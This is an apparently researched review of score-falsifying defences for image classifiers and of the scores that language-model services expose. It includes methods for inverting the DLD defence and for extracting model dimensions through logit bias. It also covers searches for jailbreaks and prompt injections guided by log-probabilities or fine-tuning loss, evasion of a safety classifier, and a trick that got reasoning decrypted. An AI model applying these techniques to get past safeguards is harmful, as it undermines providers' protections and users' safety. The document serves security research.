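The attacker would still have correct labels, because logit scaling never changes them. Dashtbani and colleagues accept this weakness, arguing that label-only attacks need far more queries, in the thousands. DPAttack already needs far fewer than that, averaging 180 on ImageNet.

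## Altering scores to mislead the attacker's search

An attacker can average out random noise, but not an error that is the same every time. Three defences therefore keep the model's label but falsify the margin by a fixed rule, so a candidate image that is closer to being misclassified often gets a worse score.

### Reversing the margin inside each interval

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, introduced the first of these defences, AAA. It divides the range of possible margins, measured in logits, into intervals of length $\tau$. If $L$ is the true margin, the middle of its interval is

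$$c = \left(\left\lfloor L/\tau \right\rfloor + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\tau ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The linear and sine versions of AAA return these margins:

$$L_{\text{linear}} = c - \alpha\,(L - c), \qquad L_{\text{sine}} = L - \alpha\tau \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi (L-c)}{\tau}\right).$$

Chen and colleagues set $\tau = 6$, with $\alpha = 1$ for the linear version and 0.7 for the sine version. In the interval from 0 to 6, the middle is 3, and the service returns:

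| True margin | Linear version | Sine version |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

Suppose a random search has reached a true margin of 4.5 and tries a better candidate, with a margin of 3.5. Under the linear version, the returned margin rises from 1.5 to 2.5, so the search rejects the candidate. It would accept a worse candidate at 5.5, so it drifts towards 6, away from the decision boundary at 0. The sine version lets the search progress from 5.5 to 4.5, but then traps it in a dip at about 4.3.

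The service changes the logits to produce the false margin, and tries to keep the reported confidence accurate as it does so. It searches for logits $z$ that minimise

$$\left| L(z) - L_{\text{target}} \right| + \beta \left| p_{\max}(z) - p_{\text{target}} \right| ,$$

where $L_{\text{target}}$ is the false margin, $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the top class and $p_{\text{target}}$ is a corrected confidence. With 100 steps of this search, the time per CIFAR-10 image rose from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds.

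On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and 2,500 queries, Square Attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.09%. With the linear version of AAA, accuracy was 80.59%, compared with 67.44% for an adversarially trained network. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy was 62.51% with AAA and 51.11% with adversarial training.

### An attack that changes direction

Chen and colleagues knew that an attacker could defeat the linear version by searching for higher margins instead of lower ones. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.36% to 57.31% within 100 queries. They designed the sine version to resist the attack, which lowered its accuracy only from 78.34% to 76.41%.

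In 2026, two groups independently published an attack that minimises the returned margin until several steps in a row bring no improvement, then maximises it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. Against the sine version, the attacker gets stuck at a true margin of about 4.3, where the service returns 0.2. Maximising then lowers the true margin to 1.7, where the service returns 5.8, and minimising from there takes the attacker across the decision boundary.

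Fu and colleagues, who reverse after 23 failed steps, tested the attack on an ImageNet network (RegNet-Y) with 2,500 queries and a budget of 0.05. Accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5% with the sine version of the defense and from 79.9% to 17.5% with the linear version. Dashtbani and colleagues call their version of the attack the Pendulum attack. With up to 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, it raised Square Attack's success rate against the sine defense from 45.80% to 74.88% when the attacker reversed after five failures, and to 81.42% after ten.

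The attack does need many more queries than plain Square Attack. With ten failures per reversal, successful attacks took 2,946 on average, compared with 115. One likely reason is that a step in either direction from the bottom of a dip raises the returned margin, so the attacker sometimes goes back the way they came. The original test used only 100 queries, far too few to reveal the weakness.

Chen and colleagues argue that real attackers wouldn't know which defence they faced, and would need queries and effort to find out. That is true of a first attack on a service, but the defence applies the same rule to every image, so the attacker has to discover it only once.

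### A mapping with gaps

Fu and colleagues concluded that any smooth stretch of the mapping gives the attacker a direction to follow. Their Dashed Line Defense (DLD) therefore jumps between two lines. Let $b$ be the bottom of the interval that contains the true margin $L$, and let $r = L - b$ be the distance above it. The service returns one of

$$L_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r, \qquad L_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - h\,r ,$$

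with $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$. It cuts each interval into narrow strips, each 0.12 wide, and uses the high line in every other strip. To produce the new margin, it changes only the top class's score.

A candidate with a true margin of 4.90 lies in a high strip, so the service returns 5.23. A slightly better candidate at 4.75 lies in a low strip and gets 0.38, so the search accepts it. The search is then stuck, because every other candidate between 0 and 4.75 gets a higher score, such as 5.02 at 4.60 or 0.60 at 4.00. To escape by minimising, the attacker has to get past the bottom of the interval in a single step. Maximising leads to a similar trap on the high line.

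On the ImageNet network, DLD kept 76.4% accuracy under plain Square Attack and 77.7% under the reversing attack.

### What the theorem assumes

Fu and colleagues also prove that plain random search almost never succeeds, even with unlimited queries. They assume that the true margin starts at $\tau$ or higher, that each step moves the image by at most a fixed distance, and that a move of that size changes the margin by less than $\epsilon$. The success probability is then at most

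$$p^{\left\lfloor (\tau - \epsilon)/\epsilon \right\rfloor} ,$$

where $p$ is the chance of getting the high line. The attacker has to pass through many margins on the way down, and landing on the low line at any of them stops the search.

With $p = 0.5$ and steps that change the margin by less than 0.5, the limit is 0.05%. The limit rises to 50% if a step can change the margin by 3, and to 100% if it can change it by more, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. Square Attack takes large steps, especially at the start. On a WideResNet, it succeeded on 27.7% of images in only 2,500 queries, so at least one of the assumptions doesn't hold in practice.

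The theorem also covers a different defence that picks the line at random for each query. An attacker can defeat it by repeating a query until two different answers appear and keeping the higher one, which always falls when the true margin falls. Fu and colleagues say this takes an average of five queries per image. If both lines are equally likely, the average is three, because after the first answer each further query has an even chance of giving the other one. Because of this attack, Fu and colleagues recommend the fixed strips, for which they have experiments but no proof.

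### The worst case and a stronger attack

Fu and colleagues tested four versions of Square Attack and took the best result as DLD's worst case. That result came from the version that uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape local minima. If a candidate raises the returned margin by $\Delta$, the attack accepts it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts at 25 and falls slowly. At the start, the attack accepts even a rise of 6 about 79% of the time, so its search is almost random.

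On the WideResNet, accuracy under the annealing attack was 60.9% with DLD and 58.1% with no defence, whereas plain Square Attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 1.6%. Annealing is therefore too weak here to measure how robust DLD is.

A much better attack follows from DLD's own formulas. Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell which line an answer came from. However, the two lines never overlap. In the interval from 0 to 6, the high line gives values above 1.8 and the low line gives values of 1.8 or less. An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can round the returned margin $v$ down to a multiple of $\tau$ to find $b$, and then calculate the true margin:

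$$L = \begin{cases} b + \dfrac{v - b - h\tau}{1-h} & \text{if } v - b > h\tau, \\[2ex] b + \dfrac{b + h\tau - v}{h} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The returned value 5.23 gives (5.23 − 1.8)/0.7, or 4.90, and 0.375 (0.38 before rounding) gives (1.8 − 0.375)/0.3, or 4.75. The attacker needs only one query and doesn't have to know where the strips are. Plain Square Attack on the recovered margins should then work as well as it does against an undefended model, leaving about 1.6% accuracy on the WideResNet. Nobody has published a test of this, but the algebra leaves little room for doubt if the service returns unrounded scores. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can take logarithms first.

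An attacker who doesn't know $\tau$ and $h$ could estimate them by gradually blending one photograph into another and plotting the returned margins. The attacker can invert the linear version of AAA in the same way, apart from errors introduced by its confidence correction. The sine version is harder to invert because a returned margin of 3.0 could correspond to a true margin of 0.6, 3.0 or 5.4.

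### Tilting the gradient

AAA and DLD look only at the margin. Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), the method of Javeri and colleagues, also uses the model's derivatives. Let $f$ be the true margin, here the difference between the top two probabilities, and $\tilde{f}$ the margin that the attacker sees. GCD looks for returned probabilities $\tilde{y}$, close to the true probabilities $\hat{y}$, that solve

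$$\min_{\tilde{y}} \; \left\langle \nabla_x f,\; \nabla_x \tilde{f} \right\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{y} - \tilde{y}\|_1 \le 0.5 .$$

A negative inner product would mean that following the visible gradient takes the attacker the wrong way. To find suitable probabilities, GCD uses the Jacobian $J$, a matrix whose columns are the gradients of the individual logits with respect to the pixels. The method has four steps:

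1. Calculate how the true margin depends on each logit, $\nabla_z f$.
2. Use the Jacobian to find the most misleading dependence, $g^* = -J^\top J\, \nabla_z f$.
3. Search for probabilities whose margin depends on the logits in a way as close to $g^*$ as possible.
4. Rescale them to add up to one, and correct them if the top label has changed.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, GCD reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.38% to 30.71%, compared with 43.41% for AAA and 47.31% for logit scaling. On an ImageNet vision transformer (ViT-B/16), GCD reduced the rate from 97.90% to 33.83%, but AAA reduced it further, to 26.74%.

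GCD can't fully reverse the gradient, at least under the approximation it relies on. If the returned probabilities are $p_i$ for the top class, $p_j$ for the runner-up and $p_k$ for any other class, the margin's dependence on their logits is

$$p_i(1 - p_i + p_j), \qquad -p_j(1 - p_j + p_i), \qquad -p_k(p_i - p_j) .$$

The first is always positive and the others are always negative, whatever probabilities the service returns. The service can change only their sizes, which tilts the gradient. Javeri and colleagues measured an average tilt of 25° to 28° during attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, and between 24.5° and 84.4° on ten ImageNet images. All of these angles are below 90°, so a small step against the visible gradient would still lower the true margin.

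They also prove that a random search with very small steps makes the wrong decision with a probability equal to the tilt angle divided by 180°. That is 16% for a tilt of 28° and 28% for a tilt of 50°, so most decisions would still be right. Their other theorem, on gradient-estimating attacks, gives only an upper limit on how far an attacker is from finishing, so raising that limit doesn't prove that the attack takes longer.

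Such a modest tilt doesn't easily explain why Square Attack almost stops. Its successes against GCD on CIFAR-10 took only 11 queries on average, so most of them probably came from the initial stripes or the first few squares. The approximation may be at fault. Javeri and colleagues assume that returned logits close to the true ones also change with the image in nearly the same way, but the defence is based on the idea that two functions can be close in value and still have different gradients. GCD solves a new optimisation problem for every image, and its solution may jump between two nearly identical images. If these jumps stop the attack, averaging over slightly different copies of each image might restore the search.

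### The adaptive tests of GCD

Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer. Averaging ten answers per step succeeded on 24.04% of images, and the Pendulum attack succeeded on 30.12%. Both did worse than plain Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.83%, so these results are little guide to how GCD would fare against an attacker who has studied it. GCD always gives the same answer to the same query, so averaging repeated answers gains nothing and uses up nine-tenths of the query budget. The Pendulum attack, which one of GCD's inventors had helped to develop, was designed for the sine curve in AAA.

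The limit of 1,000 queries also favours the defence, because successful Pendulum attacks in the earlier CIFAR-10 test took nearly 3,000 on average.

Javeri and colleagues put the extra computing time at about 15%. This seems low, because calculating a network's derivatives usually takes at least as long as running it once. For ImageNet, they save time by adjusting only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities before rescaling. The operator also needs access to the model's internals, whereas AAA and DLD need only its scores.

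### Comparing the three defences

The published tests used different networks and query budgets, although all of those below allowed changes of up to 0.05. The table gives Square Attack's success rate in its plain form and in the most successful adaptive form that each paper tried:

| Defence and network | Query budget | Plain attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine, ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 10,000 | 45.80% | 81.42% |
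| AAA-sine, RegNet-Y (ImageNet) | 2,500 | 38.3% | 58.5% |
| DLD, RegNet-Y (ImageNet) | 2,500 | 23.6% | 33.7% |
| AAA-sine, ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 26.74% | 40.53% |
| GCD, ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 33.83% | 30.12% |

GCD's 30.12% does not show that it is more robust than DLD, with 33.7%, because the attacker had less than half as many queries against GCD and attacked a different network. AAA is the only defence with results at all three query budgets. The adaptive attack does better against it as the budget grows, though the networks also change.

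The ranking also depends on how well each adaptive attack fits its target. AAA has the worst results because two groups designed an attack specifically for it. Neither DLD nor GCD has been tested against an attack designed for it, and the inversion formula suggests that DLD would rank last if it were.

### Attacks that don't need the scores

All three defences return the model's own label, so they have no effect on label-only attacks. Fu and colleagues place such attacks outside the scope of their defence. Chen and colleagues also excluded them in 2022, and considered this acceptable because they needed thousands of queries at the time. DPAttack now needs, on average, well under the smallest query budget in the table, and an attacker can use it without knowing which defence is in place.

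The defences don't stop transfer or white-box attacks either. AAA's lead over adversarial training is therefore less impressive than it looks, because adversarial training also protects against attackers who ignore the scores.

### What false scores cost users

Honest users receive the same false scores as attackers. Suppose a clinic uses DLD with a model that chooses between two diagnoses, and the margins for two scans are 4.90 and 4.75. The true confidences are 99.3% and 99.1%, but DLD would report 99.5% for the first scan and 59% for the second. If the clinic sends uncertain cases to a doctor, it would send the second scan unnecessarily. The clinic could recover the true values with the inversion formula, but an attacker could do the same.

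GCD alters the scores more on average than the other defences that Javeri and colleagues measured. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the average $\ell_1$ distance between the true and returned probabilities was 0.58, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.33 for logit scaling. Because both sets of probabilities add up to one, a distance of 0.58 means that 29 percentage points moved from some classes to others, enough to turn a confidence of 90% into 61%. The average exceeds the method's limit of 0.5, presumably because the rescaling and label correction come after the search.

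Underconfident scores can lead people to ignore good advice. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports experiments in which participants rejected an underconfident AI's advice more often, so the advice improved their accuracy less.

AAA can still have this drawback, even though it makes confidence more accurate on average. Chen and colleagues report that it lowered the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 3.52% to 2.46%, and Dashtbani and colleagues found a drop from 2.68% to 2.20%. The improvement comes from a correction that AAA adds, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on held-out images. An operator can apply that correction without falsifying any scores. Calibration error is also an average over groups of images, so it can fall while individual scores get worse. For example, a returned margin of 1 limits the top class to a confidence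 of 73%, even if the model's original confidence was much higher.

Some operators return no confidence scores. Liu and colleagues mention medical imaging systems and commercial services that withhold them because of privacy rules or limited computing power on phones. Users of these systems know they don't have a score, whereas users of a service that falsifies its scores may act on a wrong one.

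## What language-model services return

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it computes a score, or logit, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. It then converts the logits to probabilities and draws one entry. A user who sees only the text is much like someone querying a classifier that returns only labels.

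Many services have returned more than the text. Some give the log-probability of each token, usually with those of a few likely alternatives. If the model gave "yes" a 90% chance and "no" a 10% chance, the log-probabilities are −0.11 and −2.30. Some services also accept a logit bias, a number that the user adds to the logits of chosen tokens before the model samples the next token. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, gives a range of −100 to 100, which is wide enough to ban a token or force the model to choose it.

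Services also return information in two less obvious ways. Fine-tuning services train a provider's model further on a customer's examples and report a loss, which measures how poorly the model predicted them. Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and some services have shown that text to users.

### How the scores reveal the size of the model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found that the scores reveal part of the model itself. Both groups start from the model's last step, which computes the logits $z$ for a prompt $p$ as

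$$z = W\, g(p) .$$

Here $g(p)$ is a hidden vector of $h$ numbers, and $W$ is a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. $h$ is typically a few thousand, far smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

Suppose the hidden vector has two numbers, the vocabulary has four tokens, and the rows of $W$ are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Prompts with hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the logits (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1). A third prompt, with hidden vector (3, 2), gives the logits (3, 2, 5, 4), which are three times the first set plus twice the second. The logits for every other prompt will also be a weighted sum of the first two sets, so an attacker can tell that the hidden vector has two numbers without seeing it.

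In general, the answers to $n$ prompts form the columns of a matrix $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors, so the rank of $Q$ (the number of independent columns) can't exceed $h$. With slightly more than $h$ answers, the rank almost always equals $h$. Log-probabilities work as well as logits, because the two differ only by one constant per prompt.

Computers round numbers, so the mixtures are never quite exact. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculate the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and look for a sharp drop. For five of six open models, the position of the drop gave the hidden size to within one dimension. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The same calculation recovers $W$ itself, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

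With OpenAI's permission, the researchers ran the attack on its commercial models. Finding the hidden size of two older models, ada and babbage, cost $1 and $2, and recovering the whole last layer cost $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the size cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all the sizes but asked the researchers not to publish those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finlayson and colleagues, working separately, saw the drop for GPT-3.5 Turbo between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because faulty answers can only raise the count and designers usually choose powers of two.

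### Rebuilding the full scores

The rank argument needs scores for thousands of tokens, whereas OpenAI returned log-probabilities for only the top five. The logit bias closed the gap. Adding a large bias $B$ to an unlikely token $i$ pushes it into the top five, next to the token $R$ that was already the most likely. If the service then returns log-probabilities $y_i$ and $y_R$, their difference gives the original gap between the logits:

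$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B .$$

For example, if the bias is 20 and the difference is 6, the token's logit was originally 14 below the top one. Each query can measure four tokens this way, so for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 25,000 queries recover all the logits for one prompt.

Finlayson and colleagues found that an attacker who has collected $h$ independent full answers needs fewer queries for later prompts. Any new answer is a weighted sum of those $h$ answers, so about $h$ of its scores determine the rest. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the number of queries per prompt from 25,000 to about 800.

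Returning less information made the reconstruction slower but did not prevent it. Without log-probabilities, the attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias at which this happens gives the gap. Label-only attacks on image classifiers find the decision boundary by changing the image. Here the attacker moves the boundary instead. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, had already used token bias to recover full probabilities, in order to reconstruct hidden prompts. Carlini and colleagues measured the cost of several versions:

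| What the service returns, with a logit bias allowed | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability only, bias limited to −1 or 0 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| The chosen token only | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Withholding log-probabilities therefore multiplied the number of queries by about 15.

### What the providers changed

According to *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for tokens in the user's own prompt around September 2023. In March 2024, it changed the service so that a logit bias no longer affected the log-probabilities it returned. The formula above then stopped working, but as of May 2024 an attacker could still use the slower search over biases. Google also changed its service in response to Carlini and colleagues.

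Removing the logit bias would have been more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full scores without it. But developers use it to block unwanted words and to keep output in a required format. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve some of these uses.

They also tested adding noise to the logits, keeping it fixed for each prompt. More noise made the recovered matrix less accurate, but it also makes the scores less useful to honest users. Accidental randomness gave little protection. OpenAI's service returned one of several slightly different answers to the same query, and Finlayson and colleagues could tell which one from the gap between two unbiased tokens. With four variants, the attack needed 133,000 queries instead of 25,000.

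Storing the weights less precisely doesn't help either. Carlini and colleagues found the same hidden size for LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits, as expected, because a coarser $W$ still has only $h$ columns. Rounding the returned scores instead adds a separate error to each score, which breaks the exact mixtures. But light rounding may not hide the drop, particularly if the attacker adds more prompts, and heavy rounding would erase the small differences that developers use to compare candidate answers.

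A provider could also disguise the hidden size. Carlini and colleagues added random dimensions to GPT-2 Small that were too weak to materially affect its predictions, and its hidden size then appeared to be 1,024. This protects a trade secret, but the scores remain accurate, so an attacker could still use them to search for adversarial prompts.

### What services return in late 2026

The newest models return far less than those of early 2024:

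| Models | Log-probabilities | Alternatives per token |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, models without reasoning, such as GPT-4.1 | Yes | Up to 20 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Yes, in users' tests | Up to 20, with faults |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably none | Probably none |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Yes, with reported interruptions | Several |
| Google, Gemini 3 series | None | None |
| Anthropic, Claude | None | None |

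The OpenAI rows are the least certain because, according to its reference page, support differs between models. In 2025, Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models. Yet users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off in the settings they posted. Several of these models returned a server error when users asked for more than one alternative. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to turn reasoning off, so it probably returns no log-probabilities.

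Google offered log-probabilities and then withdrew them from some models within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities on Google's cloud platform as a way to build more reliable applications. Gemini 3 models returned them at first, but users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the service had begun rejecting requests for them. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug, and was told without explanation that the service was working as intended.

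According to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, Anthropic's guide for developers who switch from OpenAI, requests for log-probabilities and logit bias are ignored. Recent Claude models also reject any temperature below 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and Carlini and colleagues had warned that letting users set it freely could also leak scores.

Providers also hide the reasoning text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic's *Thinking* adds that newer models omit the summary unless the developer asks for it, and that no setting returns the original. OpenAI doesn't return the original reasoning text either.

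### What scores add to a search for adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt is text that makes a model follow injected instructions or produce something its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker who searches for one by trial and error has to know whether each change helped. Suppose the model gives a forbidden sentence a log-probability of −20, so that the sentence would appear about once in 485 million answers. If a change to the prompt raises this to −18, the sentence becomes about seven times more likely, but it is still so rare that the attacker would need log-probabilities to notice the improvement quickly.

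Hayase and colleagues used this signal to make GPT-3.5 produce harmful strings that prompts transferred from other models had failed to elicit. They also evaded OpenAI's safety classifier nearly 100% of the time. A safety classifier is an ordinary text classifier, so score-based attacks apply to it directly. OpenAI's late-2026 reference page still lists a "score" mode for its moderation model.

An attacker can use the loss from a fine-tuning service in place of log-probabilities that the provider withholds elsewhere. The loss is usually the average negative log-probability of the answer the customer wants, which is almost exactly what the attacker needs. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used the losses from Google's service to guide a search for prompt injections. The resulting prompts succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time on a standard benchmark, depending on the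 Gemini model. Withholding the loss would block this attack, but customers use the loss to see whether their training is working.

### What text alone still gives

An attacker can estimate how likely each answer is by repeating a prompt and counting the answers, much as Ilyas and colleagues counted an image classifier's labels. This works for common answers but not for a sentence that appears once in 485 million responses.

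Text can help an attacker more than a class label, however, because it can show partial progress. For example, an attacker can have a second language model grade whether a refusal is hesitant or flat. The search in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses such a grade, between 0 and 1, and needs no scores from the target. Attackers can also avoid most of the search by reusing prompts that worked elsewhere. *RECAP* (2026) retrieves them from a database in about four minutes per batch, while a leading method takes three hours to compute new ones. Withholding scores therefore removes the most precise information for guiding the search, but attackers can still use less precise information.

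Text can also reveal information that the service meant to hide. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which developers send back with each turn of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice about changes in 2026, a user could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it by editing the conversation before such a block. For new accounts created since 31 August 2026, and for every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the service now returns an error if the earlier conversation has changed. Anthropic says this is meant to stop competitors from training models on the reasoning. The change also affects legitimate software that shortens old conversations or switches tools partway through. Developers can have the service drop the blocks instead of returning an error, but the model may then generate many more tokens, which developers pay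 for.

### What researchers and auditors lose

The mixtures that reveal a model's size also identify the model. Finlayson and colleagues tested successive versions of a small open model, Pythia-70M, and found that an answer fitted only the version that produced it. An auditor could use this to detect an unannounced update. If the scores change but remain mixtures of the old answers, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If they are no longer such mixtures, the provider has probably retrained the last layer too. An auditor could also use the test to catch a company that resells an open model in breach of its licence.

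Finlayson and colleagues conclude that these benefits outweigh the harm and that providers don't need to change anything. Their argument is persuasive about model theft, since Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequence of learning one layer. But their assessment covers stolen models and hidden prompts and doesn't account for the search for adversarial prompts, where scores have most clearly helped attackers.

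The restrictions also hinder people who test for such prompts. *RECAP* notes that organisations using closed models can't fully apply the standard attacks to check their own security. Other developers lose a way to measure the model's confidence. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, one developer describes building projects for almost a year on a feature that kept disappearing and coming back. An earlier compromise, a daily limit on requests with log-probabilities, was little help to one user in *Get logprobs at output token level*, who reached the limit after three calls.

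Providers could instead give full scores only to approved researchers, but this would limit the research. Carlini and colleagues, who worked on roughly those terms, could test only the models they had permission to test and had to leave out some of the results.
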